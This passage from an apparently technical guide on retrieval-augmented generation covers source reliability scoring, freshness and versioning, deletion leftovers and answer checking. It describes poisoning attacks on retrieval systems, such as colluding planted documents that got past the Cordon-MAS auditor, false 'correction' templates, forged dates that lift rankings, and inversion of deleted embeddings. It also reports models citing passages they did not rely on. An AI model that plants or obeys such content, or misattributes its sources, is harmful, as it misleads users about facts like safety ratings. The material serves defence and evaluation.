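With λ = 0.2, a passage with a similarity of 0.78 from the reliable supplier scores 0.95 and ranks above a passage with a similarity of 0.82 from an unknown source, which scores 0.92. If λ is too large, reliable but irrelevant passages fill the results. The company should keep a separate reliability score for each subject. An attacker can still build a good record with true statements before planting a false one.

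Most sources on the open web have no checked record, so a system may have to judge them by whether they agree with others. In a system described by Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, one model turns the passages into short claims and a second, the Auditor, gives each claim a risk score:

R = I · (1 − S)

S is the share of other documents' claims about the same thing that agree with this one, and I measures how much the answer changes if the system removes the claim. The Auditor rejects claims with a risk above 0.65 and withholds those between 0.45 and 0.65. A third model then decides whether the accepted claims are enough to answer the question, and a fourth writes the answer without seeing the original passages.

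Suppose seven documents each state a pressure rating for the valve, and the claim in question has an influence of I = 0.8.

| Claim | Other documents that agree | Risk R | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planted rating against six correct ones | 0 of 6 | 0.80 | Rejected |
| Three planted ratings against four correct ones | 2 of 6 | 0.53 | Withheld |
| Four planted ratings against three correct ones | 3 of 6 | 0.40 | Accepted |
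| One corrected rating against six outdated ones | 0 of 6 | 0.80 | Rejected |

With one planted document per question, the attack succeeded on 2.1% of questions, compared with 27.5% for ordinary RAG and 14.3% for RobustRAG. But the system refused to answer 40% of ordinary questions. It answered about 49% of all questions correctly, while ordinary RAG answered 53% correctly and gave no warning about the rest. When Yu and colleagues tested a larger sample of scientific claims, the attack succeeded on 26.5% of questions even with an improved Auditor, so the 2.1% figure is probably too low.

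### Copied and colluding sources

Agreement means little if the sources copied each other. Suppose a trade magazine misprints the valve's rating and four websites repeat it. A simple count finds five sources, although only one person made a claim. If the errors of n sources have a correlation of ρ, the sources are worth about as much as

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five sources with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1. A system can look for shared origins in provenance records, links and unusual phrases, and then count each origin once. The Auditor in Cordon-MAS requires only that agreeing claims come from different documents, so it would treat the four copies as confirmation.

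Attackers can create the same effect deliberately. Yu and colleagues planted two to five documents that supported each other's false claims. The documents bypassed the Auditor in 70.3% of cases and the whole checking process in 63.3%.

The 70.3% bypass rate applies to one Auditor under one attack, not to multi-agent audits in general. Yu and colleagues don't define a bypass precisely, although an appendix refers to rates per question. The rate is also not the share of final answers that were false. The appendix gives final attack success rates of 8% and 10% on two sets of questions, but Yu and colleagues calculated these by scaling the bypass rates, not by measuring them.

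Their improved Auditor also checks whether a claim is plausible given the model's existing knowledge. In another test, they planted five documents for each question that the attack targeted, all presenting a false claim as a recent correction. The plausibility check reduced the attack's success on scientific claims from 60% to 26%. Like TrustRAG, it would help less with questions about a new valve.

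If an attacker controls every retrieved source, comparing them can't reveal the collusion. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend outside evidence, such as provenance or a trusted knowledge base. The pump manufacturer could also count votes by verified organisation, so that a supplier who uploads five data sheets gets only one vote.

### When the minority is right

Methods based on agreement can also reject correct information when nobody is attacking. Suppose a valve maker finds a defect and issues a safety notice that lowers the maximum pressure from 16 to 10 bar, while nine older manuals still list 16. A majority vote gives the dangerous answer, 16 bar, and an outlier filter may remove the notice before it reaches the model.

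A fixed order of authority handles this case better. The company can decide in advance that a verified safety notice from the valve maker overrides any number of manuals. Dates can also help if they are reliable. If no rule applies, the assistant should show both figures with their sources and leave the decision to an engineer. The system must check for conflicts before it discards any claims. In Cordon-MAS, the model that checks for conflicting evidence sees only the claims the Auditor has accepted, so the safety notice might never reach it.

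### Sources with an interest in the answer

A source can be accurate and still have a stake in the answer. Zhou, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose checking for this separately for each question and page. A reviewer rates four things from 0 to 1: the source's material interest in the question (I), how strongly the page argues for one side (A), how poorly it discloses the interest (O) and how independent it appears (P). The page's score is

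S = (I · A · O · P)^(1/4)

A valve comparison on a seemingly independent website that a supplier secretly pays for might get I = 1, A = 0.75, O = 0.75 and P = 1, for a score of 0.87. The same page might score zero for a question about how valves work, because the supplier has no stake in the answer. A supplier's own catalogue also scores zero if it fully discloses the interest, even if it exaggerates the pressure rating. The score therefore helps find hidden interests but doesn't measure accuracy.

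The system can then take one of four actions:

- *Pass*: use the page as it is.
- *Contextualise*: use it, but state the source's interest next to the claim.
- *Exclude*: leave it out of the answer.
- *Review*: send it to a person because information is missing.

Contextualising seems the most useful action for product questions, because suppliers often have the only detailed measurements. However, it is the one action Zhou and colleagues didn't test.

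Two reviewers rated 200 real web pages for 20 questions, but only one reviewer rated each page, so nobody knows how often they would have agreed. Of the 186 pages they could score, 72 reached the threshold of 0.5. Excluding those 72 pages and sending the unscored ones to review kept 62% of the evidence, counting higher-ranked pages for more. This result is based on the reviewers' scores, so it doesn't show how well software could make the same decisions.

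The larger test used 400 constructed groups of questions and 20,000 artificial search results. Zhou and colleagues adjusted the artificial scores so that their averages matched the reviewers' averages, so the match doesn't validate the method. They then used simple text classifiers to predict which questions needed a closer check. One of the best found 49% of those questions, and 45% of the questions it flagged didn't need one, even though the labels came from the same constructed data.

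### What models themselves find credible

The available evidence is discouraging for the simpler approach of letting the model decide which passages to believe. Yu and colleagues told a model to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious claims. It still supported the planted claim for 24% of questions, compared with 34% without the instruction, even after noting contradictions while reasoning. Better general performance didn't protect models either. Without a defence, GPT-4o accepted planted claims for 52% of questions about scientific claims, compared with 38% for the smaller Qwen2.5 32B.

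The way a passage presents a claim also matters. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the fixed "correction" template from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* succeeded as often as planted text written by a specially trained model, at 62% for scientific claims. Real safety notices use the same kind of language, so telling the model to distrust all corrections would be dangerous.

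Apparent consensus also sways models. *Lying with Truths* (2026) simulated social media in which a group of colluding accounts spread misleading sequences of posts to make other models believe a false explanation. On average, the attack succeeded in about 42% of cases against Claude 4.5 Haiku, 83% against GPT-4o mini and 86% against GPT-4.1 nano. These are small models, and stronger ones may do better. The models were often confident in the false explanation, and GPT-4o mini's confidence averaged above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A system that asked for human review only when the model was unsure would have missed many of these errors.

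## Checking that documents are current

A safety notice that lowers a valve's maximum pressure should override nine older manuals. The system can give the notice priority only if it can determine which document is newer and whether the others still apply. Documents carry several dates, but most of those dates can't be used to determine either.

### Five dates for one policy

Suppose an engineer asks about the hotel limit on 4 December 2026, and the search finds the old travel policy, which allows €110 a night. The company replaced it on 1 March with the policy that allows €140. The index might hold these dates for the old policy:

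| Date | Value | Is the policy current? |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 12 January 2024 | Perhaps not, since it is almost three years old |
| Last changed | 20 October 2026 | Apparently, although somebody only corrected a typing error |
| Last verified | 15 January 2026 | It was in January |
| Valid | 1 March 2024 to 28 February 2026 | No |
| Indexed | 3 December 2026 | Apparently, since the copy is one day old |

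Only the validity period shows whether a document is current. The indexed date records when software last copied the file, so re-indexing the archive makes every document look new. The date of the last change can make a document look newer or older than it is. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* that most updates to web pages are minor edits, which still reset the "last updated" date. Other pages keep their original publication date after someone adds new material. For that reason, the search tool in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) has a model judge the text of each result instead of trusting its date.

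### Questions that need an old version

If the engineer claims in March for a hotel stay in February, the old limit of €110 is the right answer. The system should therefore keep the old policy and look for the version that applied on the date t that the question concerns:

valid from ≤ t < valid to

*RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (Ishihara, Keyaki et al., 2025) describes a design, not yet tested, for medical cases. Japanese courts judge whether a doctor was negligent by the medical knowledge at the time of treatment, but they decide whether the treatment caused the harm using the latest knowledge available when the hearings close. One case may therefore need two versions of the same guideline, and a system that always preferred the newest could make a doctor look negligent for not following advice published after the treatment. The paper adds that old and new medical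 opinion often coexist for a while, so there may be no single changeover date.

Databases have long handled such cases by recording both when a fact was true and when the system stored it. With both records, the company can explain that the assistant still said €110 on 3 March because the new policy, which applied from 1 March, did not reach the index until 5 March.

### Keeping the index up to date

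A connector detects changes by regularly comparing each file's hash with the stored one, then re-embeds the chunks that differ. If it checks every 24 hours, a change goes unnoticed for 12 hours on average. Some sources send a notification as soon as a file changes, which is faster, but a lost notification leaves the old text in place until the next full comparison. The connector also has to look for deleted files and changed permissions, because neither shows up in a hash of the text.

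The hash changes with any edit, whether someone corrects a comma or sets a new hotel limit. In *HoH*, a benchmark for outdated information, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to distinguish factual changes from cosmetic edits in Wikipedia, with 96.8% accuracy. A company could use such a model to update the "last changed" date only when the facts change.

Expiry dates deal with the opposite problem, a document that nobody has edited although the facts have moved on. The right period depends on the type of document:

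| Document | Possible period | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Price list | 30 days | The search stops using it |
| Travel policy | 12 months | Its owner confirms or replaces it |
| Data sheet for a valve in use | 24 months | The supplier confirms it, and it stays searchable meanwhile |
| Safety notice | None | It stays until the issuer withdraws it |

Ishihara and colleagues quote an expert's estimate that about 20% of authoritative medical sources become outdated within five years. If 20% of the remaining current sources became outdated every five years, half of the original sources would be outdated after about 15.5 years. Price lists become outdated faster, so a single expiry period for all documents would either remove good textbooks or keep old price lists.

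Version replacement takes effect as soon as a new version arrives, but it is hard to recognise that two texts are versions of the same thing. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that when a company amends a policy from 30 to 60 days, both versions are almost equally similar to the question. Measuring the similarity between the two texts doesn't help either. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) compared 98 pairs of statements and found an average similarity of 0.81 for contradictions and 0.80 for restatements, since changing one number alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does.

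Yadav's system instead breaks a statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "Lyon hotel, nightly limit, €140". If a new statement has the same subject and relation but a different value, the system ends the old statement's validity period and links it to the new one. In four tests on changing software facts, ordinary RAG gave the outdated value for 15% to 40% of questions when it had to answer. With old statements replaced this way, the rate was 0% to 3%. Yadav's company develops the system, and each test contained only 20 to 30 simple changes. Real policies are harder to break down. For example, the hotel limit might rise to €180 during trade fairs.

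The rule also treats whatever arrives later as newer, so if a colleague uploads the old policy again by mistake, €110 replaces €140. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) tests a "no-resurrect guard" for retired facts, but a company may also return to €110 on purpose, and the software can't distinguish the two cases. A version number from the policy's owner solves this problem.

Version numbers also help the search directly. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings* reports that VersionRAG, which links the versions of each document, answered 90% of questions correctly in a test about document versions, compared with 58% for ordinary RAG. The index should leave out a file store's own version history unless each old copy has a label. Otherwise, as *ContextNest* (2026) describes, the search may return archived copies alongside the current one.

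Once the validity dates are reliable, a hard date filter before the ranking step can exclude every document that did not apply on date t. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, gave five open models either two versions of a Wikipedia page or only the latest one available on the date in question. For questions about the earlier date, giving only the right version raised the share of exact answers by 15 to 31 percentage points. However, one wrong end date hides a document completely, and the filter can also exclude a later correction of a mistake in the old version.

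### Recency weighting

Many documents have no validity dates. Recency weighting then favours newer documents without excluding older ones. One version of the formula is:

score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 2^(−age/half-life)

With a half-life of 360 days, the recency part halves every 360 days. Consider two versions of a travel policy:

| Document | Similarity | Age | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
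| Old policy | 0.82 | 720 days | 0.574 + 0.3 × 0.25 | 0.65 |
| New policy | 0.74 | 30 days | 0.518 + 0.3 × 0.94 | 0.80 |

The new policy now ranks first, although the old one matches the question's wording better. But the same rule can bury a correct document. Suppose the engineer asks for the maximum pressure of a pump that the company has built unchanged for eight years:

| Document | Similarity | Age | Calculation | Score |
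|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump manual with the pressure rating | 0.90 | 2,880 days | 0.630 + 0.3 × 0.004 | 0.63 |
| Newsletter that mentions the pump | 0.60 | 10 days | 0.420 + 0.3 × 0.98 | 0.71 |

Five such newsletters would push the manual out of the top five. With these weights, a new document can outrank a very old one whose similarity to the question is up to 0.43 higher. A half-life of 15 years for manuals would raise this manual's score to 0.84 and solve the problem.

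Experiments show the same trade-off. When Ouyang and colleagues added an age penalty to a keyword search, the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current document also fell, from 87% to 70%. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested rerankers on questions about changing and unchanging facts. It scored the rerankers from 0 to 100 by mean average precision, which measures how near the top they rank the right passages.

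| Method | Changing facts | Unchanging facts |
|---|---|---|
| Reranker without recency scoring | 62 | 61 |
| TempRALM, which adds a recency score | 78 | 40 |
| Reranker with an optimised instruction | 78 | 61 |

The optimised instruction came from an automatic search for wording that worked well on both kinds of question. It matched the recency score on changing facts without the loss on other questions, probably because the model could take recency into account only when the question called for it. A fixed formula gives the same bonus for recency whether the question is about today's hotel limit or the pump's diameter.

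### What an outdated passage does to the answer

Even with these measures, some outdated passages will reach the model. HoH contains 96,124 questions whose answers changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Ouyang and colleagues tested 10,000 of them. They gave the models the current date and the date of each passage, and told them to prefer the latest information. In the table below, the models always received the current passage and two others. Either both of the others were irrelevant, or one was irrelevant and one was outdated.

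| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 81% | 4% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 67% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77% | 54% | 4% | 20% |

In the remaining cases the model said it didn't know. Adding the current passage therefore doesn't fully fix the problem. Sorting the passages from newest to oldest raised the largest model's accuracy to 88% but lowered Qwen's to 41%, so developers need to test the passage order with their own model.

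In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform rules where the correct answer had reversed, such as a treatment that doctors no longer recommend. They then gave models one outdated statement alongside questions the models could already answer correctly without retrieval. In medicine, this overturned 30% of correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 37% from Qwen2.5 7B. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Many RAG systems include such an instruction to stop the model from relying on its own memory.

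GPT-5.5, a stronger model, still abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers, but only 16 of 79 in the other subjects. The test was harsh because the models saw an outdated document without a current one beside it. When given a current document, they followed it in 97% to 100% of cases, so they had no general difficulty using retrieved text.

The most useful result is that telling a model when a recommendation stopped applying works better than giving it dates alone. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 recommendations that were later reversed and changed only the date on which the model had to answer, from before the reversal to after it. Given the dates alone, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the new answer in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 7. When the prompt stated when the recommendation stopped applying, they switched in 50 and 47 cases. Smaller models improved much less. A chunk from the old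 travel policy should therefore carry the words "valid until 28 February 2026", because "written in January 2024" doesn't give the date the policy ended.

### False dates

An invented date on a document can change how a language model ranks it. Fang and colleagues took 100 search results per question, dated the lowest-ranked passage 2025, and made each higher-ranked one a year older. They then had seven language models rank the passages again, and all seven moved passages with newer dates up. The average date of the top ten rose by between 0.8 and 4.8 years, and one passage moved 95 places. Completely reversing the list would have raised the average by 90 years, so the typical effect was modest. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier.

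An and colleagues found that the 19 rerankers they tested often put older passages above the current one. Of the passages wrongly ranked above it, 84% to 98% were outdated, though that share depends partly on how many outdated passages each test set contained. This is compatible with Fang and colleagues' result, because they changed only the dates, while the older passages in *FRESCO* often contained richer text. A newer date can raise a passage's rank without lifting it above a more detailed passage.

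Even a page's indexed date, the date on which software collected it, can affect the answer, although it doesn't describe the content. Oh and colleagues gave each model an older and a newer version of a page, both with correct revision dates, and asked about a day when the newer one applied. They gave one version an indexed date of that day and the other an indexed date of the day after, then swapped the two. When the older version had the matching date, the share of correct answers from five open models fell by 38 to 51 percentage points. Telling the models to ignore indexed dates made almost no difference. Swapping the dates had little effect when they were months away from the day in question.

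GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost at most 2.3 points in the same test, so the strongest current models largely avoid this error. A company that runs a smaller model on its own machines to protect confidential data may see a larger drop. It can avoid the problem by keeping the indexed date out of the prompt.

Publishers have a reason to make pages look new. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that for questions about cars, the median age of pages cited by AI answer engines was 148 to 217 days, compared with 493 days for Google. These figures cover only pages with a readable date, and they don't show whether the engines chose pages because of their dates.

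An author can type any date, so the date on a document is only a claim, even if the supplier signed it. Malware analysts have the same problem with the creation time stored inside a program. *Trouble With Time* (2026) notes that nothing forces this time to be accurate. The date a scanning service first received the file is more reliable, though the file may have existed for months or years before that.

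Similarly, a data sheet with a receipt date of 3 November in its provenance record existed by that day but may be much older. The recency formula should therefore use a document's own date only if the company trusts the source to state it correctly. Otherwise a supplier can gain up to 0.3 points by writing today's date on every upload. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, a reranker that used recency reduced wrong answers by 4.6 to 10 points when the dates were correct, but never selected the current document when they were false.

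### Old versions with valid signatures

Software updates have faced a similar threat for years. In a rollback attack, an attacker sends a computer an old version of a program that has a genuine signature and a known flaw. In a freeze attack, an attacker keeps sending the computer the same old list of updates, so it never detects that a newer version exists. A signature alone stops neither attack, because the old files did come from the developer.

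The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for secure software updates, counters both with signed metadata that has version numbers and expiry dates. Applied to a supplier's data sheets, the method would work like this:

1. The supplier signs a list with the version number and hash of every current data sheet. The list has its own version number and expires after, say, seven days.
2. The intake software checks the signature and rejects any list with a lower version number than the last one it accepted.
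3. It also rejects an expired list and alerts the operator.
4. It accepts only data sheets that match the list.

The version numbers and hashes prevent a rollback, for example to a data sheet from before the safety notice. The expiry date limits a freeze to seven days. The supplier has to sign a new list every week, even if nothing has changed. Someone who steals the signing key can still issue a false list. A newly installed system has no earlier version number to compare against, so at first it depends on the expiry date alone.

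A broken connector has the same effect as a freeze attack. If the password for the policy folder expires, the connector stops copying files while the assistant keeps answering from the old ones. The company should record when it last checked each source successfully and warn users if that was too long ago.

### Deleted documents that stay in the index

Deleting a file from its folder doesn't remove every copy from a RAG system. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury et al., 2024) showed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could still use the content of a deleted document because the system had cached it. Later research measured what remains in the index after soft deletion, when a database only marks an embedding as deleted.

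In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) loaded 5,000 Wikipedia articles into each of three databases and deleted 500. In ChromaDB, they recovered all 500 deleted embeddings from the index file. The type of FAISS index they tested had no delete function. They couldn't read Weaviate's files, but its storage grew after the deletion, which suggests the embeddings were still there.

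They then used a model that turns embeddings back into text. For the ChromaDB entries, the average ROUGE-L score was 0.207, so most of the wording was lost. But names can matter more than wording, and the model recovered 25.5% of personal names and 46.4% of places from deleted biographies of 98 living people. The attacker needs the index files or a backup, so the risk comes from dishonest administrators and stolen disks, not from users who ask questions.

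On real intensive-care notes, the score was only 0.009. Liu and colleagues warn that a score this low reflects a weak attack rather than safe data. After Chakraborttii and colleagues adapted the model to medical text, the score rose to 0.232 on the notes they kept for testing.

Their remedy is key rotation. When a user asks for deletion, the system encrypts that user's embeddings, destroys the key and signs a record of the event. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings and reduced the ROUGE-L score from 0.207 to 0. The method has several limits:

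- The system must really destroy the key. An ordinary database deletion can leave it readable on the disk, so Chakraborttii and colleagues recommend separate secure hardware.
- A backup made before the encryption still contains the readable embeddings. Rebuilding the index has the same limit, so backups need deletion dates too.
- The deleted entries still take part in the search. The database moves from one embedding to its neighbours, and it passes through deleted entries on the way.

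When searches were aimed near deleted entries, 95% of the result lists differed between soft deletion and complete removal. A soft-deleted document can therefore still affect which other documents a user sees. To prevent this, the database has to remove the entry completely and reconnect its neighbours.

### Delayed permissions and old answers

Permissions can be out of date even when the text is current. Suppose an analyst moves from human resources to sales at nine in the morning, and the index copies each file's list of readers at two the next morning. The analyst can search personnel files for another 17 hours. If the index stores the group "human resources" instead of individual names, the move takes effect as soon as the system looks up the analyst's groups again. Many applications look up groups only at login, so they should repeat the lookup for each question or end the session when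 someone changes jobs.

When a company changes who can read a single document, the index still has to be updated. A second check after the search, against the live permission system, catches withdrawn permissions. It can't add documents that a user has just gained access to, but waiting for those is only an inconvenience. The company can therefore process withdrawals immediately and leave new permissions to the nightly update.

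Caching answers adds further delay. If the connector checks for changes every six hours and the cache keeps answers for 24, the assistant may quote the old hotel limit up to 30 hours after it changed. To shorten this delay, the cache can store the identifier and version of every chunk behind an answer, and delete the answer when any of those chunks changes or expires.

That rule misses new documents. When the safety notice arrives, the nine manuals behind a cached answer of 16 bar have not changed, so the answer stays in the cache. The system can compare each new document with the cached questions and delete any answers it might affect. For pressure ratings and other figures that could cause injury, it is safer not to reuse cached answers at all.

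## Checking the answer against its sources before it is used

The model can misreport a retrieved passage even when the passage is genuine, current and open to the user. The travel policy may allow €140 a night while the answer gives €160. An answer check looks for such errors after the model has written the answer and before a person or a program uses it. *Forgotten History or Test-of-Time?* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to question-answering systems of the early 2000s, which compared candidate answers with the retrieved text.

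### What to check

A full check covers three things:

- *Support*: the retrieved passages support each claim in the answer.
- *Citation*: each citation points to the passage that supports the claim beside it.
- *Completeness*: the answer leaves out nothing that would reverse its meaning.

It is easy to overlook when an answer leaves out a condition stated in its source. *A2RAG* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that permits a bank to make high-leverage trades in a region only while daily volatility stays below 2%. An answer that mentions the permission but not the condition could lead to a forbidden trade. A strict support check can catch this, because the document doesn't support an unconditional permission.

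A missing exception is harder to detect when the source states it in a separate paragraph from the rule. Suppose the travel policy allows €140 a night in Lyon, and a later paragraph excludes trips of less than 50 kilometres. The first paragraph supports the answer "up to €140 a night", but that answer misleads an engineer who lives nearby. To find this error, the checker has to look in the retrieved passages for conditions that would change the answer, and it can't find an exception that the search didn't retrieve.

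Groundedness also doesn't establish that a claim is true, only that the passages support it. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers measure hallucination, distinguishes faithfulness to a source from agreement with the facts. A claim can be fully supported by the passages and still be false, or be true without any support in them.

The evidence can also contradict a claim or leave it undetermined. If the answer gives €160 but the policy gives a different figure, the system can correct the answer from the policy. If the answer adds that breakfast is included and no passage mentions breakfast, the system can only delete the claim or search again.

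### Citations the model did not rely on

A citation can support a claim even though the model never used the cited passage. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement and helped cause the model to write it. For example, a model that knows from training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write that first and then cite any passage that agrees, which the paper calls post-rationalisation.

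Researchers copied a short cited phrase from an answer by Command R+, a model built for RAG, into another passage and asked the question again. Among answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage 57% of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited, 55% if the model had already cited it for something else, and 12% if it was a random document.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model and added a control without the planted words. When they planted four words in a relevant but uncited passage, the citation moved there for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3% on a set of web questions. The passage that supported the claim was still available. In one case, the model correctly named the actor who played the Joker but cited the plot of a Batman cartoon. Three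 versions of the model that were trained to find correct answers did no better.

The control also showed that figures for already cited passages, such as the 55% above, can mislead, because a model may keep citing such a passage no matter what anyone plants in it.

A support check can't detect post-rationalisation. To test for it, an auditor can remove the cited passage and ask the question again. If the answer still gives €140, the model could have taken the figure from another passage or from its training. This test takes an extra model call per citation, so it suits audits better than live answers. An engineer who only wants to confirm the hotel limit can use a correct citation even if the model didn't rely on it. Whether the model relied on the cited passage matters more when the company uses citations to decide which stored answers to delete after it withdraws a document.

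### One answer through a checker

Suppose the engineer asks for the hotel limit in Lyon and the deadline for the receipt. The assistant answers, "You can claim up to €160 a night. Submit the receipt within 30 days," and cites the travel policy for both. The policy gives €140 for Lyon, €160 for Paris and 30 days for receipts. A checker might handle the answer like this:

1. It splits the answer into claims that make sense alone, such as "The hotel limit in Lyon is €160 a night."
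2. It pairs each claim with the cited passage, then with the other retrieved passages in case the support is there.
3. It scores each pair from 0 to 1. The scorer can be an entailment model, which is a classifier trained to judge whether one text implies another, or a language model acting as a judge.
4. It compares each claim's best score with a threshold, here 0.8.
5. It releases the answer, repairs it, declines to answer or sends the case to a person.

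| Claim | Evidence in the policy | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hotel limit in Lyon is €160 a night | €140 for Lyon, €160 for Paris | 0.04 | Correct to €140 and check again |
| Staff must submit hotel receipts within 30 days | 30 days | 0.97 | Keep |

The first claim would have passed a simple search for the number, since "€160" appears in the policy. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, describes the same problem on a larger scale. Thousands of result entries may contain the same value for different quantities, so the checker has to identify which entry a claim refers to.

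The answer as a whole should get the score of its weakest claim:

S = minⱼ maxᵢ s(cⱼ, dᵢ)

where s(cⱼ, dᵢ) is the support that passage dᵢ gives to claim cⱼ. Here S is 0.04, while the average of the two scores is about 0.5 and hides how bad the first claim is. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, found a similar benefit with another kind of score. Using the lowest sentence score instead of the average made bad answers easier to find. The AUC, where 0.5 is guessing, rose from 0.736 to 0.814 on one benchmark and from 0.608 to 0.697 on another.

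With this formula, a claim that combines facts from two passages may score badly against each of them, so the checker should also score claims against all the passages together.

### How accurate current checkers are

Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, tested two current checkers on 495 human-labelled claims: GPT-6 Astra, used as a judge, and Jev, a commercial classifier that returns a decision and a probability but no text. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker approves and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Here it is calculated for each of 11 data sets and then averaged.

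| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims approved | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 74.1% | 13.1% | $10.70 |
| Jev, with uncertain claims sent to Astra | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |

Jev and Astra are almost equally accurate, but they make different errors. Jev approved many more unsupported claims, while Astra rejected more supported ones. The published totals imply that, at low effort, Astra rejected about 27% of supported claims and Jev about 18%. The third column matters most to a company that wants to stop false pressure ratings.

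The combined system cost a third as much as Astra alone. However, sending a similar share of claims to Astra at random worked about as well, so the saving came from using Astra less often rather than from selecting the claims that needed it. Extra effort hardly helped Astra, although the prompt included an instruction not to write out its reasoning.

There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. The company that employs Do Rosario and Atef sells RAG systems, and the benchmark has been public long enough for the models to have trained on it. Some of the apparent errors may also come from debatable labels. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) finds that human reviewers' decisions can shift once they see a model's reasons, and warns against treating one round of labelling as definitive.

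Smaller checkers can still be useful. Bouke compared several on the 2024 RAGTruth benchmark by how well they ranked individual sentences. A judge with 14 billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.853. MiniCheck, a specialised fact-checking model, reached 0.831 with about one twenty-eighth of the computation. On short factual questions, their scores fell to 0.714 and 0.647, respectively.

Bouke's own method needs no trained checker. It measures how much more probable a sentence y becomes when a language model can see the retrieved passages c:

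gap(y) = (1/|y|) · Σ [log p(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎, c) − log p(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎)]

Here |y| is the number of tokens and y₍<ₜ₎ is the text before token t. €140 should become much more probable once the policy is added to the model's input, but an invented figure should not. With a small model, this method reached an AUC of 0.717 using about one forty-seventh of the judge's computation. It works less well when the model can already produce the answer without the passages, because adding them then changes the probabilities little.

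Checking an agent is harder because an error may become visible only across several steps. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of multi-agent industrial workflows, a judge caught 92% of the hallucinations people had found, but about one in five of its flags was wrong. It agreed least with people on errors of logic and reference that required comparing steps.

Scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable. Belikova and Rykov show that the same prediction can score anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether annotators marked characters, words, names or whole sentences. The pump manufacturer would learn more from labelling a few hundred of its own answers than from benchmark scores. Those labels can also improve the judge. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that a judge's assessments matched people's more closely when it had labelled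 examples of errors from the same source articles.

If an assistant gives 10,000 answers a day with five claims each, checking the claims would cost about $447 a day with Astra and $2.40 with Jev. Checking also adds delay, which Do Rosario and Atef did not measure. A system can check the claims in parallel, but it has to hold each sentence back until the check finishes, so users can't watch the answer appear word by word.

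### How often answers are unsupported

The best evidence on commercial tools comes from law. In a 2025 study, Magesh and colleagues tested legal research products that use RAG, some of them advertised as free of hallucinations. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Current versions may do better.

The problem persists in practice. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Many may involve ordinary chatbots, but in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author had copied statements from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

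An unsupported claim can start from real source text. In *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, at least 20% of claims in every setup lacked support. Of 25 such claims examined from one system, about 60% came from combining passages and stretching their meaning too far, and the rest were hallucinations.

Agents that write long reports from the web also cite pages that don't support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of cited links worked and over 80% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, allowing more searching, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

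The method may somewhat overstate the problem because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Still, a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that a claim is correct.

Better models don't necessarily stay closer to their sources. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a test on scientific questions, GPT-5.5 gave the most relevant answers but scored only 0.417 out of 1 for citation faithfulness. When the retrieved text was noisy, the strongest models answered mostly from their training.

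### What a flag means

As with the filters for planted documents, a checker's usefulness depends on how common the errors are. Suppose 5% of an assistant's 1,000 answers are unsupported, and the checker catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Supported answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

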